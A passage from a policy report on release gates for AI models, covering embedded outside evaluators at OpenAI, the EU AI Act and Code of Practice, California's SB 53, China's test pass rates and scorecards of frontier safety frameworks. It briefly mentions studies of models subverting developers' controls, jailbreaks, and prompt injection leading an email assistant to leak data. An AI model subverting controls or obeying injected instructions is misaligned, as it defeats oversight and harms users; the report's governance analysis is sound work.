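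The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and a safety researcher can break a confidentiality rule like anyone else. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell outside evaluators, unless they know exactly what they may share. The three researchers feared this chilling effect too. A bank validator can face the same pressure, so people with the authority to take findings higher need some protection when they use it.

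The third event brought in people from outside OpenAI. In September Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

The terms vary among OpenAI's outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks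 a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most useful account of what independence means in practice. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and may read selected internal evaluations. They take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the individual assessors, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about the internal-only models, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will get the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

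The new terms are better than some earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Transluce now has editorial control apart from the restrictions on confidential material. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

This access still falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce itself rejects the comparison with employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships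 with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The assessors test and review, but none of them decides whether a model is released. Their first projects also focus on how models behave during training and internal use, rather than on whether outsiders can jailbreak the finished product. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilot began that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions. The assessors can report directly to the board committee, which helps if the committee is willing to act on what they report.

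### Executives or an independent veto?

Executives have a reasonable claim to the final decision. They can consider a jailbreak result alongside the monitoring in place, the support team's capacity and the harm a delay would cause, for example to hospitals that need the model to find security holes before criminals do. They can also withdraw a model quickly if necessary. If a release goes badly, the board can hold them responsible, which is harder when they shared the decision with an outside body and can say that it approved the release.

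An independent reviewer may also be too cautious. A reviewer with a veto gets the blame for a disaster but little credit for a useful product, so refusing is usually the safer choice for them. Reviewers who cannot read internal Slack messages or talk freely to engineers would also be making a very large decision with much less knowledge than the people they were overruling.

The case for a veto is that executives gain from a launch while other people bear much of the risk. Executives also face competitors who may launch first and, at least at OpenAI, choose their own advisers. They can overrule an advisory group even when it is right. The board's power to reverse a decision only partly solves this, because some harms happen before the board can meet and some releases can't be undone.

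These arguments suggest that the answer depends on the release. An executive's signature is enough for a typo-fixing tool. The case for a veto is stronger for published weights, or for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because a few weeks of needless delay would do less harm than a wrongful release that may be permanent.

A company could give an independent reviewer the power to hold a release for 14 days instead of blocking it forever. Only the board could lift the hold early, in writing and after hearing from both sides. The executives would keep most of their authority, but they could no longer launch before explaining their decision. The hold would do little good if the board heard only the chief executive's version, so the reviewer would need the right to address the directors without the chief executive in the room.

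## What do laws and standards require before release?

A company that sets its own release gate can also weaken it. Laws and standards could prevent this, but most let the developer set the pass mark, and few let anyone outside the company check the result before release. This section compares them by whether they require adversarial testing, whether the testing must come before release, whether failure bars release, and who checks the result.

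### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most detailed testing rules for "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices.

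Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is for, and only loosely on what an attacker could do with it. Quillmere's email assistant is probably not high-risk, although it could leak a customer's bank statements. The same assistant would be high-risk if Quillmere sold it to employers for filtering job applications.

Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is very close to a criterion fixed in advance. Quillmere's limit of 4 successful attacks in 200 tasks would fit the description. The provider chooses the threshold, which only has to be appropriate to the system's purpose. The provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

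Article 9 does not mention attackers, but Article 15 covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. The first requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies. The second requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, with measures "where appropriate" against threats such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar line between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness, the latter of which often concerns how a model responds to data unlike its training data. A system can have one kind without the other, as when a road-sign classifier that works well in fog misreads a sign that an attacker has put a sticker on.

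Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 requires red teaming by name. However, the tests under Article 9 must ensure that the system meets Article 15, and a provider probably cannot show resilience to attack without attacking the system. The provider could still choose a weak attack, because Article 15 sets no attack budget or pass mark. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

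For every category of use in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 requires the provider to assess its own system through "internal control", with no outside assessor. A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. AI in Annex I products follows the assessment procedure for the product. A substantial modification to any high-risk system requires a new assessment.

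A provider whose system misses the threshold the provider set cannot honestly complete the assessment, so failure bars a lawful release. But the provider could have chosen an easier threshold, and for most listed uses nobody outside the company has to review that choice before launch. After launch, authorities can restrict or withdraw a system under Article 83 if the provider doesn't correct formal failings, such as missing technical documentation, in time.

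None of these high-risk rules applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028.

The regulation also clarified that if a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that launches in November 2027 could therefore avoid the testing rules for years while attackers learn new methods, but an identical tool that launches a month later would have to follow them.

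Another amendment concerns products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in that law also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The provider doesn't have to prove the same thing twice, but the result depends on whether the provider's security assessment covers attacks on the model as well as ordinary software flaws.

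### A ban that depends on safeguards

One part of the same regulation already applies. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them.

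This provision comes closer than the rest of the Act to making weak robustness a reason to bar a release. According to the regulation's explanatory recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable workarounds that don't involve significant technical changes to the system. A filter that blocks plain requests but fails against a well-known jailbreak would probably be inadequate. A developer has a better defence if someone downloads its model and retrains it to remove the safeguards.

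The regulation specifies no test and no maximum attack success rate. A provider that wants to show its measures are adequate will still need some adversarial testing, and a successful attack may produce illegal material. The recitals address this by treating red teaming to check compliance as a legitimate use, where national law provides a defence.

No authority has to approve an image generator before launch. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most others.

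### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, is the central provision for developers of leading chatbots. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from a model's high-impact capabilities and could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

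Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not state when the testing must happen. Recital 114 adds that the evaluations should take place "in particular prior to" a model's "first placing on the market", and that the testing can be internal or external. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a separate duty.

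A developer could therefore satisfy the testing clause by running the tests and documenting the results, even if they were terrible. It would then have to rely on its mitigations to satisfy the next clause. Article 55 does not expressly ban releasing a model that fails the tests.

Once a model is released, the European Commission can request under Article 93 of the EU AI Act that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, possibly after a structured dialogue. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the weights have been published, however, the provider cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

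### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) makes these broad duties much more like a release gate. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code's Safety and Security chapter goes through four steps:

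1. Identify the systemic risks. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk, partly through model evaluations.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If not, add safeguards and start again.

In the third step, the signatory defines measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do and explains how it will use them. It also adds a safety margin for the limits of its evidence, including the possibility that attackers will get around the safeguards.

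Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, signatories must first take the steps needed to make them acceptable, which can mean withholding the model or restricting access to it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares developers' policies with the Code, summarises the measure as a commitment to base "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risks are acceptable.

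Adversarial testing contributes to that decision in two ways. The safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. The evaluations must also test the safeguards under such attacks, in more depth the more the decision depends on them.

Unlike most rules, the Code also covers the attack budget. Testers should match the skill of the attackers in the risk scenario and have adequate computing power, staff and access, including access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, which is twice the two weeks that Quillmere gives its red team.

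Qualified outside evaluators must normally take part. A signatory can go without them if it searched properly and failed to appoint any, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify as similarly safe or safer, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. If a developer knows that an update made a model easier to jailbreak, the model should therefore not qualify, even if it is no more capable.

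The Code also requires a developer to update its report when something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does. The Code's examples include a change in the model's behaviour and a development that casts doubt on earlier evaluations. The second example could cover a powerful new jailbreak technique.

The Code also addresses conflicts of interest by requiring signatories to divide responsibility for owning, monitoring, overseeing and providing assurance about the risks. One accepted way is to put monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development. The chief executive can still overrule that executive, because the Code gives no veto to the risk officer or the outside evaluators.

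It gives none to the AI Office either. The developer must submit its Model Report by the time it releases the model, and the report must justify in detail why the developer accepted the risks and describe how it made the decision. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version contains the justification. Officials might therefore not read the test results until the public already has the model.

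This is formally a blocking gate with no waiver, but its strength depends on how the developer defines acceptable risk. OpenAI's own governance framework has the same problem. The main improvement is that a regulator can challenge the developer's reasoning, which it receives without the redactions that developers make in public reports.

### California and the US government

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors, and how they review the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company.

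The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out release above a 5% jailbreak rate and the company releases a model at 8%, it breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not specifically require adversarial testing, and it has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model.

By the time of release, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

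According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be useless, but waiting to regulate could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

California still has to settle how specific the frameworks must be, among other important details. If vague frameworks are acceptable, publishing a numerical pass mark for release exposes a company to legal risk, while promising to use its judgement exposes it to very little. When xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, whatever its reasons, it left the attorney general with less to check. Requiring companies to state the test, the attack budget and the consequence of failure would reduce the legal advantage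 of being vague.

The Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. In November 2026, the report described the federal government as still working through these questions.

The federal government has experience with voluntary testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The institute could test the models and suggest improvements, but the companies still decided whether to release them.

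Federal agencies face a stricter rule when they use AI themselves. In April 2025, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 gave them a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that largely determine whether someone receives a public benefit. The safeguards include testing before deployment, and an agency has to stop using a system that doesn't comply. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement with a written justification, but must track waivers and report them to the budget office. This is a blocking gate with a formal waiver process, although the memorandum doesn't specify adversarial tests and applies to the agency using the model, not the company that released it.

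### Voluntary standards

In its section on managing risk, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, calls for an organisation to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. If the risk is unacceptable, the framework recommends stopping safely until the organisation can manage it. A companion document on generative AI, from July 2024, recommends red teaming against attacks such as prompt injection. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance and does not check the result.

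ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Its controls include defining how to verify and validate a system, specifying the criteria, and meeting the appropriate requirements before deployment. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies doing so. The standard is stronger than NIST's framework in one respect, because independent auditors can certify an organisation against it. But they certify the management system and do not attack the models. Quillmere could earn a certificate even if its well-documented limit allowed 40 successful attacks in 200.

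The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, became the basis for EN 304 223, a baseline standard from the European standards body ETSI. Under this voluntary standard, developers must test the security of models and systems before release, and operators must test before deployment. It recommends independent testers with relevant skills and treats a major update as a new version that needs fresh tests. The standard was written with threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection in mind, but it sets no numerical pass mark.

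### China's pass rates

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements for pre-release testing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public-facing services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, specified how to carry out the assessment. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

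TC260-003 required three banks of test questions, from which assessors draw samples:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for 31 kinds of harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

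The third bank is a sensible check on excessive refusals. The 31 kinds of content range from discrimination and privacy violations to material that undermines state power or "core socialist values", so a high score measures political censorship as well as safety.

The pass rates also measure robustness fairly loosely. A model can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass, a result compatible with a true rate of answering such questions of up to about 7.6%. Even at 5%, a user who made 14 independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. The tests also use fixed questions and do not require an adaptive attacker.

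The provider can assess the service itself or hire someone else to do it, but it must submit the report with its filing. The authorities can then refuse to accept the filing, which keeps the service from launching. The EU's AI Office has no equivalent power before the public gets access.

### Banks

Bank supervision offers a mature version of the internal gate. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority's current principles on model risk, SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Like the American guidance of 2011, they call for independent validation and limits on models with significant weaknesses. They also require exceptions to be temporary and approved, and supervisors can examine whether banks comply.

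These principles cover both AI and traditional models but don't specify adversarial testing. A bank could validate a fraud detector thoroughly on past transactions without asking anyone to try to evade it. Fraudsters adapt much as jailbreakers do, so a sensible validator would test for evasion anyway.

### The answers compared

| Instrument | Adversarial testing required? | Before release? | Does failure bar release? | Who checks? |
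|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Implied, not named | Yes | Yes, but the provider sets the threshold | Usually the provider; a notified body in some cases |
| EU ban on intimate and child-abuse imagery | Implied, not named | Safeguards must be in place at release | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | AI Office or national authorities, afterwards |
| EU Article 55 | Yes | According to a recital | Not expressly | AI Office |
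| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Developer and outside evaluators; AI Office receives the report |
| California's SB 53 | Not by name | Assessment summary due by release | Only if the developer's own framework bars it | Attorney general |
| US agreements of 2024 (voluntary) | Government may test | Access before and after release | No | AI Safety Institute |
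| US memorandum M-25-21 (agencies' own use) | Not by name | Yes | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver | The agency; budget office receives waivers |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommended for generative AI | Yes | Recommended if risk is unacceptable | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Not by name | Yes | Depends on the organisation's criteria | Certification auditors, for the management system |
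| UK code and ETSI baseline (voluntary) | Security testing | Yes | No pass mark | Developer and operator, preferably with independent testers |
| China's generative AI standard | Fixed question banks | Yes, for services that must file | Yes, through the filing | Provider or hired assessor, then the authorities |
| UK bank principles | Not by name | Validation before use | Restrictions or a temporary exception | Independent validators; bank supervisor |

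## How widely have organisations adopted such gates?

Many organisations now check AI systems before using or releasing them. Far fewer publish a rule that a failed check stops the release, and hardly any define failure with a number. Most laws let the developer set the pass mark, so how strict a release gate is usually depends on the company's own policy.

"Adoption" could mean anything from an engineer trying a few jailbreaks on a Friday afternoon to a signed no-go. This scale separates the possibilities:

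| Stage | What the organisation does | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| No testing | Releases models without attacking them | Nothing |
| Testing without a rule | Attacks some models, when staff have time | Any results it chooses to publish |
| Written rule to test | Attacks every model the rule covers | Whether each release has results |
| Blocking rule | Withholds a model that fails, unless someone signs a waiver | Whether the rule defines failure |
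| Blocking rule with public evidence | Publishes results against its criterion, and what it did after a failure | Whether the decisions match the rule |

The scale measures how firmly a company has committed to a gate, not how well it tests its models. A company with an excellent red team and no rule may release safer models than one with a strict rule and a weak red team.

### What frontier developers have promised

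Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have the most detailed rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability, 9 cover how often to test, and 8 set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no such conditions.

A company can promise to halt development without promising to withhold a release, or the reverse, so the next table covers release commitments. It draws on the companies' policies and two assessments of them: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

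| Developer | Must it test safeguards against attack? | Does failure block release? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It must show that safeguards work once a model reaches High; attacks are one suggested kind of evidence | Yes, if leadership finds the safeguards insufficient | Blocking rule |
| xAI | It must evaluate models before public release | Yes, if xAI finds the risk unacceptable | Blocking rule |
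| Microsoft and Amazon (2025) | They retest models with safeguards in place | Yes, though the terms are loose | Blocking rule |
| Anthropic | Its 2025 policy promised stress tests; the 2026 policy adds regular risk reports | Less firmly than before | Between a rule to test and a blocking rule |
| Google DeepMind | It evaluates how well safeguards work, but has discretion over which to use | Unclear | Written rule to test |
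| Meta | Its 2025 policy promised stress tests only for models it did not plan to release | Less firmly than before | Between a rule to test and a blocking rule |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral | No published policy | No published rule | Testing without a rule, at most |

None of these companies reaches the last stage through its policy alone, because that takes a record of actual decisions.

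Oddly, Meta promised to stress-test safeguards for the models it kept inside the company, which face the fewest hostile users. Its new policy, published in April 2026, covers several kinds of release, including open release of a model's weights. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited its threat modelling but complained that Meta did not disclose its thresholds.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.2 from April 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months, independent of model releases. A report on all the company's systems may catch risks that a hurried pre-launch memo would miss. But if Anthropic launches a model between reports, outsiders have to rely on the model's system card to understand that decision.

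The latest policies are longer than earlier ones but weaker in some respects. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Whether Anthropic even considers a pause now depends partly on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

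*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares successive versions of two companies' policies, including their commitments on adversarial testing. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards, but it had dropped the promise by August. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's policy stated that the company "will" update its safety case through red teaming, while version 3 stated only that it "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary. Both companies may have kept testing exactly as before, but the later policies commit them to less.

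### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0% for a criterion it never mentions, 50% for a decent but incomplete answer, and 100% for an exemplary one. Vague commitments such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones.

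The overall scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Four of the 65 criteria are especially relevant to a release gate:

| Company | Overall | Clear go/no-go procedure | Halt if safeguards fall short | Measurable pass mark for safeguards | Proof that safeguards suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
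| Meta | 21% | 75% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | at least 50% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | at least 50% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 11% | at least 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | at least 50% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The companies describe who decides, and how, much better than they state what would count as failure. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scores 75% for its decision procedure but zero for a measurable pass mark and zero for proof. Its framework contains no number for executives to compare the test results with.

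Six companies share the best score for proof, 25%. They earned it mostly by promising to stress-test safeguards or to evaluate models again with safeguards in place. None showed in advance that its safeguards would be strong enough. xAI scored 10%, which is poor but not far below the best in the industry.

The overall score is a bad guide to the strength of a gate because the relevant criteria carry so little weight. For proof that safeguards suffice, the weight is

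0.40 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 1.75%

Going from no proof to perfect proof would raise a company's overall score by less than two points. The rule about halting counts for 3.25% of the total, and the measurable pass mark for less than 1%. Most of the score depends on other things, such as whether the company has a risk committee or names the risks it leaves out.

Some individual scores are debatable too. xAI gets 0% for a measurable pass mark, although its policy at the time included the limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries. The researchers may have treated this as a measure of the model's risk instead of its safeguards. They also gave xAI 50% and Google DeepMind 10% for promising to halt, whereas METR lists Google DeepMind, but not xAI, among the companies with conditions for halting. The researchers and METR may have read different versions of the policies. They may also have disagreed about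 whether a heavily hedged promise counts, since xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

A more basic limit is that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses what companies promise, not how good the promises are or whether they are kept. A company can score well for having a capability threshold that is far too high, or for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI, while one that tests very well in private may score badly. The paper cites one broken promise, xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card after it had committed to share its test results.

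### A second opinion in 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its ratings in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies, though not every expert graded every subject. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Alibaba and Z.ai each received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute's order among the Western companies is similar to SaferAI's, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, and only the grading was independent. (SaferAI also updated its own ratings in July 2026, so its scores for individual companies may have changed.)

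The experts found that thresholds were rarely numerical and that few companies gave anyone independent the authority to stop a release. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to release decisions. The institute's evidence sheet lists xAI's August 2025 policy, so this criticism may not apply to the December version, which tied deployment to numerical limits.

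The institute also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing relates to use by its own staff. It said that outside testers had finished after a period of broad internal use. The testers' results could inform the public release but came too late for the decision to give staff the model.

### What companies report about themselves

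Companies can also describe their testing through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7 countries. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains two quite different kinds of statement about release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a blocking rule for models with High or Critical capability. Of its testing in general, OpenAI says that evaluations surface risks that "inform" changes to the model or "deployment gating decisions", and that red-team findings often lead to new safeguards. This description of general testing would fit an advisory review as well as a gate.

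Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, access to versions of the model for several months. Few organisations could match that. Although the testing was thorough, OpenAI doesn't say which findings would have kept GPT-4o from launching, so the example doesn't show that a bad result would have stopped the release.

OpenAI wrote the answers itself, but a questionnaire like this is still useful because it puts claims on the record, where a journalist or former employee can contradict them. It would be more useful if it included questions about how many release candidates had missed a criterion and what happened to each.

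### Chinese and open-weight developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) publish the weights of many of their models, and none has published its own safety framework. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Mistral, Z.ai, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute promised to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists all six as having missed that commitment. DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised to publish a framework.

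DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed commitments drafted by a research institute under China's industry ministry. Signatories agree to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in frontier fields, but the commitments don't specify a test or what happens after a failure. A Future of Life Institute reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic.

China's question tests and filing rules amount to a blocking gate for Chinese models, with a numerical pass mark and an outside authority. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published anything that specific. However, the Chinese rules apply to services for the Chinese public, and they offer little protection once someone abroad has downloaded the weights and removed the model's refusals.

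Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that releases them has more reason to adopt a strict gate than one that keeps them on its own servers. But four of the best-known developers that release weights have published no rule at all.

### Companies behind the frontier

Smaller companies do not always have weaker rules. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest.

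G42 promises annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework, and has a governance board of its general counsel and three executives responsible for AI or technology risk. Microsoft puts its framework under independent internal audit and commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills and interviews its engineers about early signs of danger.

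*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers two explanations. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies. Alternatively, a company whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold can promise almost anything, because it doesn't expect to have to keep the promise soon. The second seems more likely for rules about extreme risks, but it explains audits and drills less well, because they cost money every year whether or not the models are dangerous.

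Banks in Britain and the United States, and US federal agencies, already face external rules that can block the use of a model, but those rules don't specifically require adversarial testing.

### Organisations that buy AI

Most organisations don't build models. The best recent figure for them comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a survey of organisations in several regions, ranging in size from 1,000 staff or fewer to more than 100,000. In the survey, 64% said they had a process for checking how secure AI tools are before starting to use them, up from 37% a year earlier.

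The 64% consists of 40% of organisations that review their tools periodically and 24% that check them once. Periodic review is better, since a supplier can change a model after the customer has approved it. About a third of organisations have no process.

The rise of 27 percentage points is large, and at least some of it is probably real. But the "process" in the question could be anything from a two-week attack by specialists to a questionnaire about where the supplier stores data. The respondents' worries suggest that many have the latter in mind. Their most common concern about generative AI for 2026 was data leaks (34%), followed by attackers' growing capabilities (29%). In the previous edition, 47% named attackers' capabilities and 22% named data leaks.

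The survey question doesn't cover whether anyone attacks the system or what happens after a bad result, so an organisation that answered yes could be at any stage on the scale, even "no testing" if its process is only a form. If half of the organisations with a process attack the AI system, and half of those would delay a launch if the attacks succeeded, only 16% of all organisations would have something like a blocking gate. Both fractions are guesses, but they are consistent with the survey results.

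The 64% also doesn't measure the share of AI use that someone has checked, because a bank with 100,000 staff counts the same as a small firm. And employees may use tools that their security department doesn't know about, in which case a truthful yes from the organisation covers only the tools that went through the process.

A better survey would ask who ran adversarial tests on the last AI system an organisation deployed, what result would have blocked its release, and whether any result ever had. Respondents find it easier to exaggerate a general process than a particular event.

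Research on engineering practice also supports the more cautious reading. Nirujan and colleagues conclude that production systems still make limited use of the controls researchers have proposed. Applying strict criteria, they excluded 426 of the 455 main-search papers they read in full. However, their review covers responsible AI in general, so it cannot provide a percentage for adversarial testing.

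### Relying on the supplier's tests

Suppose Quillmere builds its email assistant on a model it rents from a large developer. Quillmere cannot inspect the weights, and may not know which filters the developer runs or when they change. It has a few security engineers, while the developer may have had a hundred outside experts attacking the model for months. It is sensible for Quillmere to rely on the developer's tests for jailbreaks and bioweapons risk, because it would do the same work less well.

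But the developer never tested Quillmere's product. It didn't know that the assistant would read strangers' emails, have access to bank statements and be able to send replies. Even a model with excellent results on the developer's prompt-injection tests could leak a customer's data if Quillmere gave it too many permissions. OpenAI notes in its Hiroshima report that what is acceptable in one product may be high-risk in another.

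OpenAI also lists "unclear responsibilities in shared accountability models" among the risks it watches for when other companies build on its systems. The supplier may expect the customer to test the finished product, while the customer assumes the supplier already has.

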